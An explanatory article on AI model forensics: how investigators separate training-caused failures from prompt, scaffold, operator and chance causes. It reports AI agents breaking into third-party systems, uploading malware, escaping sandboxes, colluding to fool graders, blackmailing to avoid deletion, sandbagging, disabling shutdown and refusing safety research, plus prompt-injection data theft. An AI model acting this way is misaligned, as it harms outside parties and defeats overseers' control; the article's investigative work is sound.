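# Forensic evidence for tracing an AI model's failure to its training

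## What it means to trace a failure to training

Model forensics is the investigation of why an AI model did something harmful. Most of the models investigated are large language models, which developers train on huge collections of text. Companies run them as chatbots or as agents, which use software tools and act over many steps with little supervision. When an agent wipes a database or breaks into a stranger's server, there are several possible explanations. Training may have given the model a tendency to act this way. The model may have misunderstood its situation. Somebody may have written a faulty instruction, the software around the model may have failed, or the person in charge may have been careless.

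The wider field, AI forensics, is young and somewhat scattered. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) credits Baggili and Behzadan with naming it, and takes its basic question from Schneider and Breitinger, who ask whether an AI system caused the event and, if so, what triggered the action. Once investigators know that the system caused the event and what triggered it, tracing the failure to training means asking whether a differently trained model would have responded to that trigger in the same way.

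### From training to action

A language model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how it responds to any text. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of existing writing, and scores each prediction with a loss function. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a model that assigns a high probability to "the" after "to be or not to". Its *p* for "be" is small, so the loss is large, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make "be" more likely next time. The model may learn any regularity that lowers the loss, including ones that nobody wanted. CSET mentions a medical model that learned to predict disease from the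 hospital watermarks on chest X-rays instead of the anatomy.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant and often complies with harmful requests, so developers put it through post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL): the model attempts tasks, people or automatic graders score the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training can introduce errors that have little to do with the pretraining data. CSET attributes two well-known oddities to this stage: a surge of flattery in ChatGPT in April 2025, and a fixation on goblins in GPT models a year later, which came from two post-training processes compounding each other.

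In ordinary use the weights stay fixed after training, and everything else that shapes the model's behaviour is circumstance. A developer or a deployer (the company that builds the model into a product) writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions that come before the user's words. A scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, read the result and act again. The model also receives the user's request and, as the work goes on, a growing record of its own earlier steps and the files, web pages and error messages that its tools return. It uses all of this to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software often draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs from an identical start can diverge at any token and produce quite different results.

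A model's behavior can depend on the software around its weights as well as on the weights themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 goes to a few vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. If Mythos 5 carries out a harmful request and Fable 5 does not, the difference may come entirely from the safeguards rather than from training.

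### Disposition, misalignment and mistake

A disposition is a stable tendency of a trained model to act in a certain way across many situations. A single bad act cannot establish one, since it may have come from an unlucky random sample or an unusual situation. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of reasoning models into variance, the erratic part, and bias, the systematic part, which is where a disposition belongs.

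A model can have a disposition that leads to a failure without meaning any harm. *Model Incrimination*, a paper that works through six settings in which models behave suspiciously, reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, takes shortcuts because of a real tendency towards less effort. The researchers found no substantial evidence that Kimi recognised it was going against the user's wishes, though confounds kept them from ruling it out.

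The usual vocabulary for that second matter comes from Shah and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which lays out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AI. Misalignment, in their definition, occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. A mistake is a harmful output from a system that did not know of the harm. (If the user wanted the harm, they call it misuse.)

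Shah and colleagues interpret "know" very broadly. They count harm as misalignment when it has intrinsic reasons, meaning factors that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the model or its training process. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe, a small detector, to read it from the model's internal activity, even if the model can't put it into words. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. In their example, a model tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral.

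*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the essay that makes the general case for model forensics, borrows the terms "misalignment" and "mistake" but defines them more narrowly. A bad action is misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising it. The narrower definitions are more useful to an investigator because they leave room to ask whether a given mistake came from training. If a flaw in the training process were enough to make a harmful act misaligned, almost any failure that came from training would be misalignment by definition.

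Mistakes do come from training, though. The essay describes how Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic's investigators concluded that the model had mistaken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attacker's attempt to hide instructions in what a model reads, and that training against such attacks had taught it to ignore them.

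"Know" and "motive" are awkward words to apply to a language model. The essay acknowledges that a model may have a thought at one point in its computation and lack it at the next, and it treats motives only as simple factors that help explain behaviour in many contexts. On this approach, saying that a model knew a fact means that the model represented it somewhere in its written reasoning or internal activity, and doesn't imply that the model felt guilty.

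Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways training can produce misalignment. In specification gaming, the developer rewards the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an unintended goal that fits the training data as well as the intended one, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only in new situations. The researchers imagine a coding model rewarded for how many of its changes go live. While reviewers look closely, writing good code and getting code past the reviewers mostly require the same actions. Later the developers come to trust the model and review its code less closely, and it starts shipping poor code that nobody catches. An investigator who studied only the week of the failure would find the lax review but miss the much earlier reward that taught the model to exploit it.

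### Training as a cause

The claim that training caused a failure is a counterfactual. It means that the failure would have been much less likely in the same situation if the developer had trained the model differently. If P(F | T, S) is the probability of failure F when a model with training T is in situation S, the claim is that P(F | T, S) is much larger than P(F | T′, S), where T′ is some specified alternative training.

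The claim is about probabilities because the outcome depends on random draws, so a single good run under T′ shows very little. The situation, including its faults, has to stay the same, or the model trained under T′ may behave better only because its test was easier. Saying that some different training would have prevented a break-in is trivial, because a model with no training would never break into anything. A useful claim has to specify the change, such as leaving out one batch of documents or one set of RL tasks and keeping the rest.

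The parallel claim about circumstances is that P(F | T, S) is much larger than P(F | T, S′), where S′ is a situation with, say, a clearer prompt. Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files in 40% of runs when its instructions are ambiguous and in 1% when they are clear, while a differently trained model does so in 1% of runs either way. Either clearer instructions or different training would have prevented nearly all the deletions, so there is no meaningful way to divide the 40% between the two.

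CSET makes a similar point informally, saying that an AI system's surprising behavior rarely has just one cause. Proving that the deployer's prompt was bad therefore doesn't clear the developer's training, or vice versa. If both were necessary for the failure, blame depends on who should have prevented what, and experiments on the model can't settle that.

Experiments can help developers choose a remedy. The warning-shot essay imagines a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and was trying to make the system faster, a clearer instruction should be enough, or a crude filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them. But if the model was knowingly subverting oversight, it may well find a way around the filter, and the company needs sturdier and more expensive protection. Aditya and Gerson, who start from a similar story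 about an agent that plants a bug in its own monitor, point out that what looks like conclusive evidence of bad intent may be confusion, since language models often do strange things. When Anthropic's own audits turn up harmful compliance, it similarly asks whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded.

The remedy also depends on where the tendency comes from. In the Opus 4.5 case, the model's confusion came from training, so a better instruction might fix one product but leave the tendency in every other product that runs on the same weights.

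### The Mythos 5 incident

The most detailed public investigations so far date from 2026 and concern incidents in developers' own tests. Evidence on failures in consumer products is more limited. One of the test incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic pretrained the model on public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then post-trained the model heavily to behave in line with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have.

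The test was a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside firm. The model had to break into the systems of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic wanted to measure raw ability, so it ran the model without the classifiers and monitoring that usually accompany its released models, though with its safety training in place. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The test machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed.

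Mythos 5 got onto the open internet and, while trying to get the flag, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It needed an account to do this, and at one stage it looked for money to pay for a phone number to register with. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet it was using was simulated, and continued.

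The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's system leaked credentials to the model, which used them to get into the firm's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package. Anthropic discovered this only in late July, in a review of 141,006 test runs that it began after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models.

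Circumstances were necessary for this incident. Anthropic believes it would not have happened if the environment had been sealed as intended, and thinks a prompt specifying which systems were in scope would likely have kept the model off the internet. Because a failure can have joint causes, this does not settle what part training played. Anthropic first called the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later changed its mind.

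The upload was a mistake, however reckless, if the model took the internet for a simulation, and misalignment if it represented the systems as real and went ahead anyway. Neither definition fits well in the case between these, where a model reasons its way to whatever belief lets it continue.

Two reports bear on whether Mythos 5 would do it again. The system card, published weeks before Anthropic found the incident, reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain that case. But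 the counterfactual requires knowing how often the model acts this way, and two incidents are not enough to establish a rate.

Anthropic searched the training for the cause of the biased reasoning it had observed in the run, but could not identify a single root cause. Many parts of the training may each have contributed a little, or the search may have missed the part that mattered.

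## Separating the model's part from the prompt, the software and the operator

Training was only one possible cause of the Mythos 5 incident, along with an open network connection, a prompt that set no limits and a misunderstanding between two companies. Smaller accidents also have several possible causes. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent he had built around Claude to find a computer on his network and log in to it, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to change the computer's system settings until the computer was unusable. The model chose to continue, but Shlegeris had also given it broad access, his software let it run commands while he was away, and his request didn't include a stopping point.

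*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites this case and offers a way to sort the causes. The approach is borrowed from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back to conditions, supervision and management.

### The rival causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are the training data, feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold, which stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handles its task. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscriptions need recurring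 billing, choose a riskier card form than necessary, or leave out error handling.

This scheme needs some adjustment for tracing a failure to training. Its system factors include the system prompt and the scaffold as well as training, so a "system" failure may have nothing to do with the weights. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the last step in the causal sequence, not as an alternative to the other causes. If an agent misunderstood its instructions, training may have left it prone to that misunderstanding, or the instructions may have been bad enough to mislead any model.

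Several of these causes combined in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues identify a scaffold that failed to filter the email, an inbox open to malicious text, and a model that complied. They could not tell from public information whether the model mistook the attacker's commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They write that investigators would need the model's reasoning, detailed activity logs and the records of Copilot's defences to settle this.

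The table below adapts their scheme. It separates training from the other system factors, and adds the operator and plain chance.

| Cause | What it predicts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The failure recurs under varied prompts and scaffolds, and a differently trained model fails less often in the same situation | The exact model version, other models for comparison, and records of training data, feedback and methods |
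| System prompt | The failure starts when the wording changes and stops when the old wording returns | The full prompt and a dated history of changes |
| Scaffold or tools | Different models fail in similar ways with the same software, and repairing it helps all of them | Logs of what each component received and passed on, with tool versions and errors |
| User's request or outside text | The failure depends on a particular ambiguous request or malicious document | Everything the model read, including emails and web pages |
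| Operator | Tighter permissions or closer supervision prevent the harm, even if the model still attempts the action | Permissions, network settings and records of supervision |
| Chance | Most reruns from the same starting point end without the failure | Many runs with the same version and settings |

Several rows may fit one incident. The randomness of model decisions also limits what a single rerun can show. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* cites forensic researchers who consider this randomness a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did.

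### The swap test

An investigator can test many of these predictions by changing one thing at a time. The first test is to run a different model in the same situation. If the failure rate drops sharply, that points to something in the original model. The investigator then runs the original model with a different system prompt or scaffold, and a sharp drop here points to the situation. Both drops may occur, as in the earlier example of a model that deleted files only when its instructions were ambiguous.

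Anthropic carried out the first step after the 2026 incidents. It built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and ran eight Claude models in it. Anthropic counted the runs, out of 150, in which a model took at least one severely harmful action: faking an identity, planting something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second set of tests used ordinary coding and data tasks that the models could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain them.

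| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture the flag) | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5's 82% in the first test is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 150 runs were independent, the standard error on each rate is about three or four percentage points, and the next-highest rate is 43 points lower. The two-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to distinguish from chance. Greater ability doesn't explain Mythos 5's result, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the models it compared, and its rate was 33%. Most likely, something in Mythos 5's weights made it more willing to do harm in this situation.

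Swapping the models can't show which part of their training is responsible, because they differ in many parts at once. The situation matters too, since all eight models did severe harm in at least some runs. The models' ranking also differs between the two tests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to leave its sandbox, but by Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often, despite a fairly ordinary 27% in the capture-the-flag test.

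Anthropic warns against taking the capture-the-flag rates at face value. An AI auditor ran the scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The auditor also reacts to each model, so each one faces a slightly different situation, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. Anthropic also does not know how often real users set impossible tasks or leave authorisation unclear.

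The other difficulty is that the models were right to think they were in a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people or companies as bots or actors. If B is the event that a model treats the situation as fake and H is severe harm, then in these tests

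P(H) = P(B) × P(H | B).

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that the situation was fake, P(B), and were less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude that, P(H | B). A low P(B) might just mean that a model was worse at spotting a fake, perhaps because the auditor's messages happened to be more convincing in those runs. P(H | B) is better evidence of recklessness, because a model that can't reliably recognise a simulation will sometimes mistake a real situation for a fake one, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

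Anthropic also replayed the real incident transcripts with other models, keeping the preceding text identical. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading its malicious package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back in all of them. But at the point where Anthropic's unreleased internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back and Mythos 5 did so in about 38% of replays. Each replay covered only one turn, and most models were continuing another model's work. Anthropic chose these moments because the original model had gone ahead with something harmful, so that model may hold back less often at those points than it usually does.

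Removing an instruction from a prompt can show how much it contributed to a failure. Hopman and colleagues, as reported in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, tested models that faced deletion and could blackmail a human. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the instruction accounts for the 68-point difference. The remaining 18% could come from another part of the prompt or from something the model learned in training.

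### Two product failures

Companies sometimes make these swaps in public while trying to fix a product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly, and the next day it began restoring the previous model.

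OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, called this "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller account that followed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

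Replies became more balanced after OpenAI restored the old model, which supports its claim that the update caused the problem. However, OpenAI had changed the system prompt the night before, which may have contributed to the improvement. The comparison also can't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not describe retraining the model without the new reward. It admits that its launch process had no test for sycophancy and that it released the update although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

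A few weeks later, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by Ezell and colleagues, xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". By that account, the model was following an instruction, and another model given the same prompt might well have done something similar.

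From the outside, the two failures looked similar because both appeared suddenly after the company had changed something. Grok's fixation on one topic looks more like the result of an instruction, but a system prompt could also make a chatbot flatter people. Ezell and colleagues class both as system factors, although only OpenAI's explanation involves training. To check the explanations independently, outsiders would have needed Grok's prompt history, OpenAI's reward data and both sets of GPT-4o weights. In practice, they had to rely largely on the companies' word.

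The GPT-4o case also shows why a successful fix is poor evidence of the cause. A system prompt can suppress a tendency that came from training, and training can compensate for a bad prompt. Even if OpenAI's emergency prompt had stopped the flattery completely, the training rewards could still have caused it.

### Ten benign explanations

Researchers who have investigated alarming model behaviour have often found an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases, including the blackmail experiment.

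Three more of them also come down largely to instructions:

- Models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow shutdown. They were confused about whether the problems or the shutdown instruction came first, and stopped once the prompt made this clear.
- Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one specified tool after that tool became corrupted. It stopped when the prompt explained what to do if the tool failed.
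- DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test, apparently because it thought the user wanted it to.

In four cases, the explanation lies in what the model took the situation to be:

- Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after mistaking planted text for an attack.
- Models in the Claude 4.5 family refused to help with some safety research, possibly because they took the requests for attempts to get around their safeguards.
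- Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its tests as puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences.
- Gemini models sometimes recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and purposely took it.

The last two cases look more like bad working habits. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because it gave more weight to completing the user's task than to the risks. Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, but it often included the practice answers in the prompt. It stopped when the software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

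"Benign" in this list means that the model probably didn't knowingly go against anyone's wishes. Training may still be responsible, as with Opus 4.5's learned habit of ignoring suspicious text. Replacing Anthropic with another company in the planted text could help to distinguish that habit from an effort to protect Anthropic's reputation. A model protecting Anthropic should hide criticism of Anthropic in particular, whereas a model with an overly broad defence against attacks should also disregard similar text about other companies. Either result would suggest a cause in the weights, but the remedies would be very different.

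With DeepSeek R1, the prompt is a more likely cause. In *Why did my model do that*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave the model a maths test and a file stating that if it scored above 50%, the developers would erase its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying it. R1 sometimes failed on purpose. Its reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a high or a low score, so what looks like self-preservation may have been a response to an unclear prompt.

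R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs after the researchers added a sentence saying that the aim was to measure its maximum ability. In some of those runs, it noted the new sentence but gave the file priority. The researchers then tried fuller changes. In one version, they removed a line about seeing whether the model could be deployed, marked the warning as a note for developers and lengthened the file, so that the warning looked less like an instruction. R1 underperformed in 6.3% of runs with that version.

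Singh, Kroiz and colleagues also tried their changes on OpenAI's o3, and the underperformance again largely vanished. They concluded that confusion almost entirely explained both models' behaviour. Bronson Schoen, who had worked on an earlier study of o3, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a model that is merely confused about what the user wants should also underperform when a high score has bad consequences other than losing deployment or abilities. In his data o3 didn't, but it did underperform to avoid those two losses, even under many prompts that never mentioned deployment. The researchers accepted that this answered one of their objections and that their o3 result could mislead people on its own, but they remained confident about R1.

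Schoen also argued that some combination of edits will almost always make bad behaviour disappear. The researchers replied that they had aimed their edits only at the confusion, and had designed them for R1 before trying them once on o3. That is a fair defence against the charge that they kept searching until something worked, but the same edits could still have weakened a real motive, for example by making the threatened consequence less prominent.

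The ten cases can't establish how often alarming behaviour is benign. The researchers say they compiled the list to emphasise that it often is, and roughly half the cases come from their own work or that of close collaborators. They also write that investigations in the literature have largely found benign explanations, but they don't count the investigations that didn't. Anthropic came to doubt such an explanation for its own incidents. In July 2026 the company said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, much like the explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After further experiments, Anthropic decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that the reasoning behind those beliefs was biased.

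An investigator still needs some starting estimate, and Bayes' rule shows how much it matters. In odds form, with E as a new piece of evidence, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | knowing violation) / P(E | mistake).

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. An investigator impressed by the ten cases might start with odds of 1 to 9 that the agent knowingly went against the customer's wishes. The investigator makes the instructions explicit, and the agent deletes the files again. Say the chance of this result is 80% if the agent is knowingly disobeying and 10% if it is confused. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 8, giving 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47%. A colleague who thinks the ten cases were chosen too selectively and starts at 1 to 3 ends up at 8 to 3, or about 73%.

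These numbers are invented, and the 10% is especially doubtful because R1 often persisted after what looked like a clear explanation. If a confused agent has a 40% chance of deleting the files again, the second deletion only doubles the odds of intent, and the first investigator's odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. So before treating the second deletion as a sign of intent, the investigator should check whether the agent's reasoning reflected the new instructions at all.

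## Reconstructing what an agent did

To find out whether an agent's reasoning reflected its new instructions, an investigator has to see what the agent read and wrote before it acted. That record may fill a page for a chatbot's reply, but an agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens. The agent may also be one of thousands working at the same time, and it may have done some of its work on other people's computers.

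### Which records to keep

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table below largely follows their list, with a last row added because of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full transcript with raw reasoning | Shows what the agent read, wrote and did, and whether it mentioned a rule before breaking it |
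| Exact model version and settings, such as temperature (how random the model's choices are) | Lets investigators rerun the same model and group incidents that share a version |
| System prompt, with dated changes | Helps to separate an instruction from a learned tendency |
| Tool calls, results, errors and tool versions | Shows whether a broken tool or a hostile web page came before the failure |
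| Snapshots of files and tools before, during and after the run | Shows what really changed, whatever the agent reported |
| A timestamp for each action | Puts events in order and lets investigators match them with outside logs |
| Change logs for training data, feedback and methods | Shows what differed between a version that failed and one that didn't |
| Logs that the agent cannot reach | Gives investigators something to check the other records against |

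Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. Redacted logs, the exact version, non-sensitive settings and a description of the tools are enough for a report. Developers and deployers should also keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every part of the scaffold. If the scaffold fails to pass on an error message, for example, the model's own log won't explain why the model ignored the error. They should also keep the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. Change logs are probably the most useful for tracing a failure to training, because they narrow the search to what the developer changed.

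These logs contain private data and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose keeping them for a default period, which companies would extend if an incident needed further investigation. The default could be longer for agents that give financial advice or use a customer's accounts. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored unless the law requires it, which would leave an investigator with very little evidence.

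Thirty days is short compared with the time it can take to notice a problem. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

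That was 81 days after the event, and Anthropic could still connect the tip to a particular model and task. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 30-day default retention period, the transcript would probably have been deleted by then, leaving the police with no good way to find out why an AI had sent them a false tip.

### Finding the relevant runs

Even a company that keeps all its records has to find the relevant runs. Anthropic's first review, which turned up the Mythos 5 incident, covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic started the review on July 23, 2026, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

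The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning environments, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

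The chance that a scan like this finds a given incident is

P(found) = P(flagged) × P(recognised | flagged),

so anything the first pass skips is lost for good. Finding the four known incidents is a fairly weak test. A scan that catches only 80% of such incidents, each independently of the others, would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it ran the scan.

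The first pass works better for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others. In the police-tip case, the model was supposed to be using live web pages, so signs of internet access would not have distinguished that run from harmless ones. An investigator would have had to search for something else, such as forms the model submitted.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information.

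The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program using one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a sealed internal OpenAI model that it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

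On July 8, an agent with an impossible task asked for help by leaving a message in an internal store of software packages that the agents shared. Other agents found it and replied. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated grader would go through their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such grader, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. Instead, they put a great deal of effort into trying to fool this imagined grader. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly a search for information about how the grading worked. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and,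 according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the same package store. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an earlier message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down on July 4. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on July 7.

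This early history is relevant to whether training caused the attack. OpenAI had trained the sealed internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and an unintended message board and internet access were available during part of that training. The model may have learned then that looking for other agents and a way out was a good response to an impossible task. The July transcripts can't settle this, because they show what the model did after training.

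METR's agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training. METR also received only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store without the old messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old store's data, but METR saw no message-board traffic from the ten days before the switch.

### Estimating what was missing

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much they covered, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. METR found the transcripts for three of these, and OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then repeated the check on around 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated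 the coverage at roughly 30%.

The transcripts that OpenAI picked for their relevance contained less than a third of the relevant activity. The transcripts alone might not have revealed this gap, which METR could measure only because it had the messages as a separate record.

On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more transcripts, found with a simple search for any run that touched the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then sampled another 100 messages and located the exact action that wrote 93 of them. It identified a likely author for six more and found no likely author for the last. From this, METR estimated that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

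A result of 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with true coverage of about 86% to 97%. METR's figure is reasonable, and it is consistent with a separate estimate that 3–4% of activity vanished when the agents' computing environments reset. But METR's figure covers activity on only one message board, so the sample could not include an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever writing there. METR also found some agents exchanging files through outside services, though it thinks these carried only a small part of the communication.

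### Putting events in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for single actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. METR had to work them out. Agents sometimes came across the real time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and METR used these moments as fixed points. If actions *a* and *b* have known times *t*ₐ and *t*ᵦ, an action *k* between them gets the time

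*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ) × (*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

Suppose an agent's tenth action took place at 12:00 and its twentieth at 12:10. The formula puts the fifteenth at 12:05, even if the agent spent nine of those minutes waiting for one command to finish.

METR tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and prediction is easiest inside a cluster. METR also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. METR had interpolated half of these times, and its estimates were within a few minutes of the true ones.

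The estimated times are accurate enough to establish that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on July 11, but they may not be accurate enough to establish which of two agents had an idea first, particularly near the beginning or end of a transcript. One apparently tampered record appeared to be older than the message board. METR thinks either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or this wasn't really tampering.

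### Matching the record with outside systems

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Three days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its systems and at first did not connect it to the break-in. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

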